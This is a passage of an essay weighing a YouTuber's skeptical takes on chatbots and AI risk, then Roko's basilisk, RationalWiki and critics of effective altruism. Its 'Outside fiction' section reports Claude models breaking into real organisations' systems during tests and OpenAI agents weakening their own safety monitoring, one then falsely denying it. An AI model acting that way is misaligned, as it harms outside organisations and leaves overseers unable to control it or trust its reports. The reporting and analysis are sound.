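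The comparison with ELIZA is misleading about the technology. Joseph Weizenbaum programmed ELIZA with hand-written rules, and it could never have summarised Jung. The comparison describes the people using chatbots much better. Watson had just read *Solaris*, Stanisław Lem's novel about an alien intelligence that humans fail to understand because they are only looking for a mirror. Novella makes a similar point with a term from psychology, "hyperactive agency detection", our tendency to see a purposeful mind where there isn't one.

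### The blurry JPEG and the theorem

Watson takes another comparison from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who described ChatGPT in the *New Yorker* as a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang's essay opens with a photocopier that used this kind of compression on a floor plan. The three rooms had different areas, but in the copy they were all labelled 14.13 square metres. The copy was sharp, so nobody had reason to distrust it. Similarly, a chatbot fills the gaps in what it has stored with plausible text that looks just like the rest.

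Chiang saw one way his comparison might fail. The most efficient way to compress a million worked sums is to learn arithmetic, because then you can throw the sums away and calculate the answers. He thought the models of the time hadn't learned arithmetic, since they got large sums wrong.

Watson was blunter, saying that chatbots like Sydney had "absolutely nothing to do with" intelligence. That was an overstatement in 2023, and it is untenable now. In November 2026 a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, announced the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), and human experts have since worked through the proof. Nobody had written this proof before, so the system could not have retrieved it from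 a blurry copy of the web.

Novella's latest post is only seven months old, but it has dated too. He asked ChatGPT whether he should walk or drive to a carwash 100 meters away to wash his car, and it recommended walking. When he changed the wording slightly, it said he would need the car. He took this as a sign that it wasn't thinking, and advised anyone who wanted to expose a chatbot to "get technical and specific". Mathematics is technical and specific, and some AI systems can now prove hard theorems. The carwash answer is still wrong, and it shows how uneven these systems' abilities are. But proving a hard theorem isn't evidence of feelings, so Watson could give up her claim about intelligence and keep everything she says about LaMDA.

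### Answers without sources

Misinformation was what scared Watson about Bing. Google had just released a promotional video for its own chatbot, Bard, in which a user asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. If Google's own advertisement could get this wrong, she asked, what would happen when a ten-year-old asked about the attack on the US Capitol and a chatbot told him that the CIA had staged it? Wikipedia readers can follow the footnotes, but a chatbot's remixed answer gives them no sources to check.

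Chatbots now often provide links, which partly meets her objection. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and graded about 3,000 answers on sourcing, accuracy and other criteria. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously at fault in 31%, for instance because the assistant attributed a claim to an outlet that hadn't made it, and 20% had major factual errors. The answers came from free versions in mid-2025, so the best current models may well do better. But a wrong link is arguably worse than none, because it makes the answer look as if somebody had checked it.

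Watson was also worried that people are already bad at judging sources. By one viewer's account, she argued in a later video that AI replaces thinking and not just rote memorisation. There is some evidence for this. Conner-Simons, in *Your brain on AI*, describes a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab in which people tried to tell real news from fake. With a chatbot's help, they were 21% more accurate at first. By the fourth week, they were 15% worse without it than they had been at the start, and about a quarter of them thought they had improved. One short study can't establish what years of use will do. Still, Cramer, in *AI’s impact on cognitive ability*, cites a Pew finding that one in five American teenagers get news from chatbots, so many young people will soon be in the same position as Watson's ten-year-old.

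She didn't foresee that chatbots might also talk people out of false beliefs. Gupta's *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* reports on 2024 experiments in which people debated a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by 20% on average, though by less if the theory was central to their worldview. According to TechRadar's *Can AI make you less gullible or is it a conspiracy?*, 2,190 people took part, and a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% of them accurate. To Vima describes another experiment in which a chatbot led people to rethink antisemitic conspiracy theories and see Jews more favourably.

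In those experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to debunk the theories. Other people can give it different instructions, and Watson did warn about "purposeful manipulation" as well as mistakes. 80,000 Hours recounts that in July 2025, after changes to its instructions, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler for 16 hours. So her fear was reasonable, but the "tsunami of misinformation" she predicted isn't a good description of a technology that can also debunk it.

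### Outside fiction

Watson's explanation, even where it is right, is less reassuring than it was in 2023. Sydney could threaten people, but it could only produce text. Many models now work as agents, which means that they carry out tasks on computers themselves. If a model that can send emails and run programs imitates a rebellious machine from a novel, any emails it sends still reach people.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal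 it.

The models were trying to do the tasks their makers had assigned them, not rebelling. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News (October 2026) reported a case closer to the stories Watson had in mind. OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Neither report shows that a model wanted freedom or resented anyone, but Watson can no longer dismiss the whole subject as fiction.

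### Present harms and future dangers

Three months after the Bing video, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Watson doesn't seem to have made a video about that warning or others like it. Her view has to be inferred from the LaMDA script, where she says that Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, is more fun to think about than "what is happening right now" but less important.

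Other critics have developed this into a full argument. On a KQED podcast, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute call AI's boosters and doomers "flip sides of the same coin" because both tell the public that the technology is immensely powerful and inevitable, which suits the companies selling it. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks when someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. Until then, he says, we have real problems to deal with. He based this partly on how badly the best coding models did at anything beyond simple demonstrations. Coding models can do far more now, so his argument is much weaker than it was.

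Skeptics had argued about this for years. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that AI was not an existential threat. Torres (2017) replied in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that Shermer had misunderstood the problems AI safety researchers work on. Novella used to worry about sentient machines with their own agenda, then decided that we could relax, because machines without feelings can do all the work we need and would never rebel. By March 2023 he thought this was also a mistake, as he explained on the NESS site, because an AI with a goal, a free choice of methods and enough power could do terrible damage without feeling anything.

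His example, which he admits is simplified, is social media. Companies told their algorithms to maximise viewing, and the algorithms did it by showing people more and more radical material. He thinks the collapse of civilisation is unlikely but possible, and that there is a range of lesser disasters short of it, some of which we are already living through. On this account, Watson's worries and the doomers' both come from companies giving powerful systems goals without knowing how the systems will pursue them. 80,000 Hours evidently agrees, because its video *The day Elon Musk’s AI became a Nazi* used Grok's meltdown, a harm that had already happened, to interest people in the risks of much more capable AI.

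The two concerns can still conflict. Money and political attention are limited, and anyone who ranks causes by strong longtermism's arithmetic will put surveillance and bad search results near the bottom. Some remedies conflict too. A government that let only a few licensed companies build the most powerful systems might make a catastrophe less likely while giving more power to the opaque corporations that Watson distrusts. Plenty of other measures would address both concerns. A law requiring companies to let outsiders test their systems and to report failures promptly would be as useful against another chatbot like Grok as against a model that breaks into a stranger's network.

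## Roko's basilisk and the skeptics' ridicule of the rationalists

Roko's basilisk is an imaginary AI that tortures people for not helping to build it. Skeptics who find Skynet silly find the basilisk even easier to ridicule. RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that debunks pseudoscience and crank ideas, did more than anyone to make it famous. No transcript has turned up in which Watson discusses the basilisk, LessWrong or the Zizians, a violent group that grew out of the rationalist community.

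### Roko's argument

Roko was a prolific LessWrong contributor and an intern at Yudkowsky's research institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute hoped that someone would one day build a "friendly" superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans that would do what humanity would want if we knew more and had thought for longer. On 23 July 2010 Roko suggested that this AI might do something horrible. RationalWiki and LessWrong both describe his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

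1. About 150,000 people die every day, and a friendly superintelligence could save many of them. It would therefore want people to have built it as early as possible.
2. It can't change the past, but it can have a policy of punishing anyone who understood the danger of human extinction and didn't give everything they could to prevent it.
3. A person alive today who predicts this policy has a reason to give more, so the threat works before the AI exists.
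4. If that person has died by then, the AI can punish a simulation of them. Many people on LessWrong thought that an exact copy of your mind would be you.
5. People who have never thought of the threat can't respond to it, so the AI has no reason to punish them. Reading the argument is what puts you in danger.

The idea is called a basilisk because of its last step. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", a basilisk is an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it.

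The third step, the strange one, comes from a real puzzle in decision theory. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so under causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by its effects, you should defect. But if you are playing against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice, so cooperating gets you $10 and defecting gets you $1.

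Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, which accounts for this link between the two choices even though neither causes the other. Roko applied the idea across time. If Alice can predict exactly what a future AI will do, and the AI can work out how she responds to her prediction, then their choices are linked like those of the two copies, even if Alice dies centuries before anyone switches the AI on.

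Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

### Why the threat fails

Let $B$ be what the AI gains if its threat persuades someone to help, $c$ what it costs to punish someone who doesn't, and $p$ the probability that the threat persuades them. Compared with making no threat, a policy of punishing everyone who refuses has an expected value of

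$$pB - (1-p)c.$$

Once the AI exists, each person has either helped or not, and the AI can no longer affect $B$. It would only lose $c$ by carrying out the punishment. LessWrong commenters made this objection at the time, and under causal decision theory it is enough to refute Roko's argument.

A believer in timeless decision theory can reply that the AI should choose the best policy, not the best act after the event. Then $p$ matters, but the AI's targets have some control over $p$. If they resolve never to give in to blackmail, $p$ is zero, the policy is worth $-c$, and a rational AI won't adopt it. Yudkowsky similarly advised, in his first reply to Roko, accepting trades that benefit both sides and ignoring blackmail. He expected a fully developed decision theory to recommend this, although nobody had proved that it would.

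The AI could also bluff. If people believe the threat, it collects $pB$ whether or not it punishes anyone, and bluffing saves it $(1-p)c$. To rule out a bluff, Alice would need to know the AI's workings in extraordinary detail. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried. This is probably the most damaging objection, because it applies even to people who would give in to blackmail.

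Finally, a different AI might torture everyone who helped to build Roko's, and we have no reason to think one much more likely than the other. Yudkowsky pointed this out in the original discussion. The objection resembles the usual answer to Blaise Pascal, who argued that we should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. A different god might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward. According to RationalWiki, Roko himself accepted the comparison with Pascal in 2020.

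This last objection doesn't work against every argument about small probabilities and enormous stakes. Astronomers can count asteroids, and nobody has as good a reason to think that tracking them will cause an impact as to think that it will help prevent one.

A commenter called Owlmirror pointed out a problem with the simulations under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a 2020 post on Freethought Blogs. If the AI can accurately reconstruct the dead, it can bring back everyone who died while waiting for it, so it has much less reason to punish anyone for the delay. If it can't, it would be torturing a different person, not you. Owlmirror later noticed a possible exception, that the AI might be able to copy only people who are still alive when it arrives, but in that case anyone who dies before then is safe.

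### What happened on LessWrong

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, and within four hours deleted the post and the whole discussion. He then banned the subject from the site until October 2015.

LessWrong's own page says that most commenters rejected the basilisk argument, although in the popular version of the story the rationalists believed it and panicked. LessWrong has an obvious interest in disputing that story, but RationalWiki, which mocks LessWrong elsewhere, also says that the deleted comments included "extensive refutation". It adds that some commenters were frightened and complained that reading the post had made their punishment more likely.

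A 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers asked whether they had ever felt anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 79.4% said no, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% said yes. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages are rough. They also measure anxiety rather than belief, and people can feel anxious about an idea they don't believe. The distress was sometimes serious, though. Roko reported that someone at the institute had terrible nightmares about the idea, and a few months later he wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to it.

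Yudkowsky has always denied that he believed Roko. He explained in 2014 that Roko's version had struck him as obviously wrong, but he was afraid some unknown variant might work. He was also shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that could get people tortured would post it publicly. His 2010 comment fits this explanation only partly. In it he warned readers not to think about blackmailing superintelligences "in sufficient detail", and said that Roko had potentially given them more of a motive. But he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself.

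He didn't believe this particular threat, but he took threats of this kind seriously enough to censor a discussion of them. People who found that funny had understood him well enough, but others misunderstood him and thought he was using the basilisk to raise money. If that had been his aim, he would have promoted the idea instead of banning it, as the Freethought Blogs writer told one reader.

Roko wasn't raising money either. He thought that the institute should change its plans so that its AI could never use threats against the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. (He did also suggest buying a lottery ticket and promising any winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of you would win and pay the AI what you owed it.)

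### How RationalWiki made it famous

RationalWiki began in 2007 as an answer to Conservapedia, a conservative rival to Wikipedia, and shares much of the skeptic movement's subject matter and sense of humour. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote in its article on LessWrong that the site had to censor an idea for everyone's sanity because it was so horrible, adding, "Yes they really do believe that." According to LessWrong, the editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's reaction.

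The ban made the mistake hard to correct because LessWrong's moderators were removing the arguments against the basilisk along with everything else. For several years, RationalWiki was the main place to read about it. Worried LessWrong readers started emailing RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors wrote a separate page partly for them. The page makes fun of the idea at length, but in one section the editors patiently address frightened readers. They list the many unlikely things that would all have to be true for the threat to be real, and suggest seeing a therapist if the arguments don't help.

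In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, one user noticed that RationalWiki's page was at the top of Google's results and suggested that LessWrong publish its own page explaining what its members actually thought. LessWrong did so in 2015, when it lifted the ban.

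RationalWiki now says that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky thinks the basilisk is real, but that they accept almost all the premises that lead to it. This is a fairer charge, and the Freethought Blogs post makes it too. But Roko's argument requires that a friendly AI would torture people and that a rational person would give in to it, and Yudkowsky rejects both claims.

### Laughing at a conclusion

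If an argument is valid and its conclusion is absurd, at least one of its premises must be false. Philosophers call this kind of refutation *reductio ad absurdum*. A good joke can make people see how absurd the conclusion is, but it can't show which premise is false.

Roko and the people who laugh at him agree that something has gone wrong if a benevolent machine tortures people for giving too little to charity. Roko blamed the machine's design. Yudkowsky blamed the assumption that blackmail would work, and the writer on Freethought Blogs, among other objections, doesn't accept that a copy of him would be him. A reader who just laughs may instead give up a different belief, such as the belief that advanced AI could be dangerous. But Roko's scenario assumes that AI development goes well, whereas most people who worry about AI worry that it won't, so they can reject the basilisk and still worry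 as much as before.

Mockery is also a poor guide to what people believe. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) introduces the basilisk as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists", and calls these people "the most exhausting humans who ever lived". West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes Carl Brown, of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, who calls the basilisk a "belief" and says it is unhinged. His description of the threat, taken from a book by the journalist Tom Chivers, is accurate, but a community can invent a scenario and argue about it for years while still thinking it is wrong.

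The joke comparing the rationalists to a religion is more interesting, and some scholars have taken the comparison seriously. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, an article in the journal *Implicit Religion*, examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments and how such ideas returned among people who define themselves against religion. This may help explain why the basilisk frightened some of them, but it doesn't settle whether any particular claim about AI is true.

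Prominent skeptics and rationalists are still arguing about manners as well as evidence. In October 2026 the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander accused the psychologist Steven Pinker, a well-known skeptic about AI risk, of making personal attacks. Pinker denied this, saying he had mostly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026) joked in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he had proposed a public debate only because California wouldn't let him challenge Pinker to a duel. Pinker's reasons still need an answer, even if Alexander is right about the attacks.

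Asterisk describes the Zizians, who have been linked to six violent deaths, as a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists. Robert Evans covered them in a comic four-part podcast series with episode titles such as "How Harry Potter Fanfic Inspired a Death Cult". *Rationalism and EA on the Behind the Bastards podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless recommended the series as a good picture of how the movement looks from outside. Its writer noted that Evans distinguished between being a cult and creating fertile ground for cults, and stressed that the rationalists as a whole were not a cult.

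### Hossenfelder, Thorn and Gerard

Watson's FTX video is one of a small number of popular criticisms of longtermism and effective altruism. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who explains science to a large YouTube audience, made a video about Elon Musk and the longtermists in October 2022. Her central objection, which resembles Watson's, is that if nearly all the value is in the far future, as longtermists think, then a disaster that kills a huge number of people but leaves enough survivors to rebuild hardly matters.

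Effective altruists complained that Watson had misrepresented them. They have a point, because someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a terrible war can still think the war is terrible. But her objection applies to strong longtermism when money is short. A donor who ranks causes by their effect on the far future will spend less on disasters that humanity would certainly survive, however many people they kill.

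Abigail Thorn, the actor and writer behind the YouTube channel Philosophy Tube, discussed effective altruism and the crypto crash in a 2023 video. She argued that the movement's ethics suit the rich because they focus on how a wealthy person should give money away, and much less on how he got it or why he should decide where it goes. Effective altruists, including some who disagreed with her, praised her for being fair to them.

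Effective altruists usually reply to this kind of criticism that they support political reform whenever they expect it to do the most good. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours made that case in 2015 in "Effective Altruists Love Systemic Change". This answers the complaint that they only care about charity, but a billionaire who funds a political campaign has even more influence over other people's lives than one who buys malaria nets. Thorn's criticism is harder to escape than Watson's because it applies to any very rich donor, even one with modest philosophical commitments, while Watson's worst cases require an effective altruist who is also a utilitarian and a longtermist.

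David Gerard, a longtime RationalWiki editor who writes the blog Pivot to AI, is more hostile than either of them. He sees effective altruism as an outgrowth of the rationalists, and malaria nets as the respectable front for their real interest in AI. The Freethought Blogs post similarly says that the movement started with people donating to MIRI.

Effective altruists can answer that the history is wrong. Giving What We Can began in 2009 as a pledge to fight extreme poverty, and global health received the largest share of the movement's money for most of its existence. Gerard has a stronger case about where the movement is heading, since 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on advanced AI. But it publicly explained the decision, so donors who would rather fund malaria nets can still give elsewhere.
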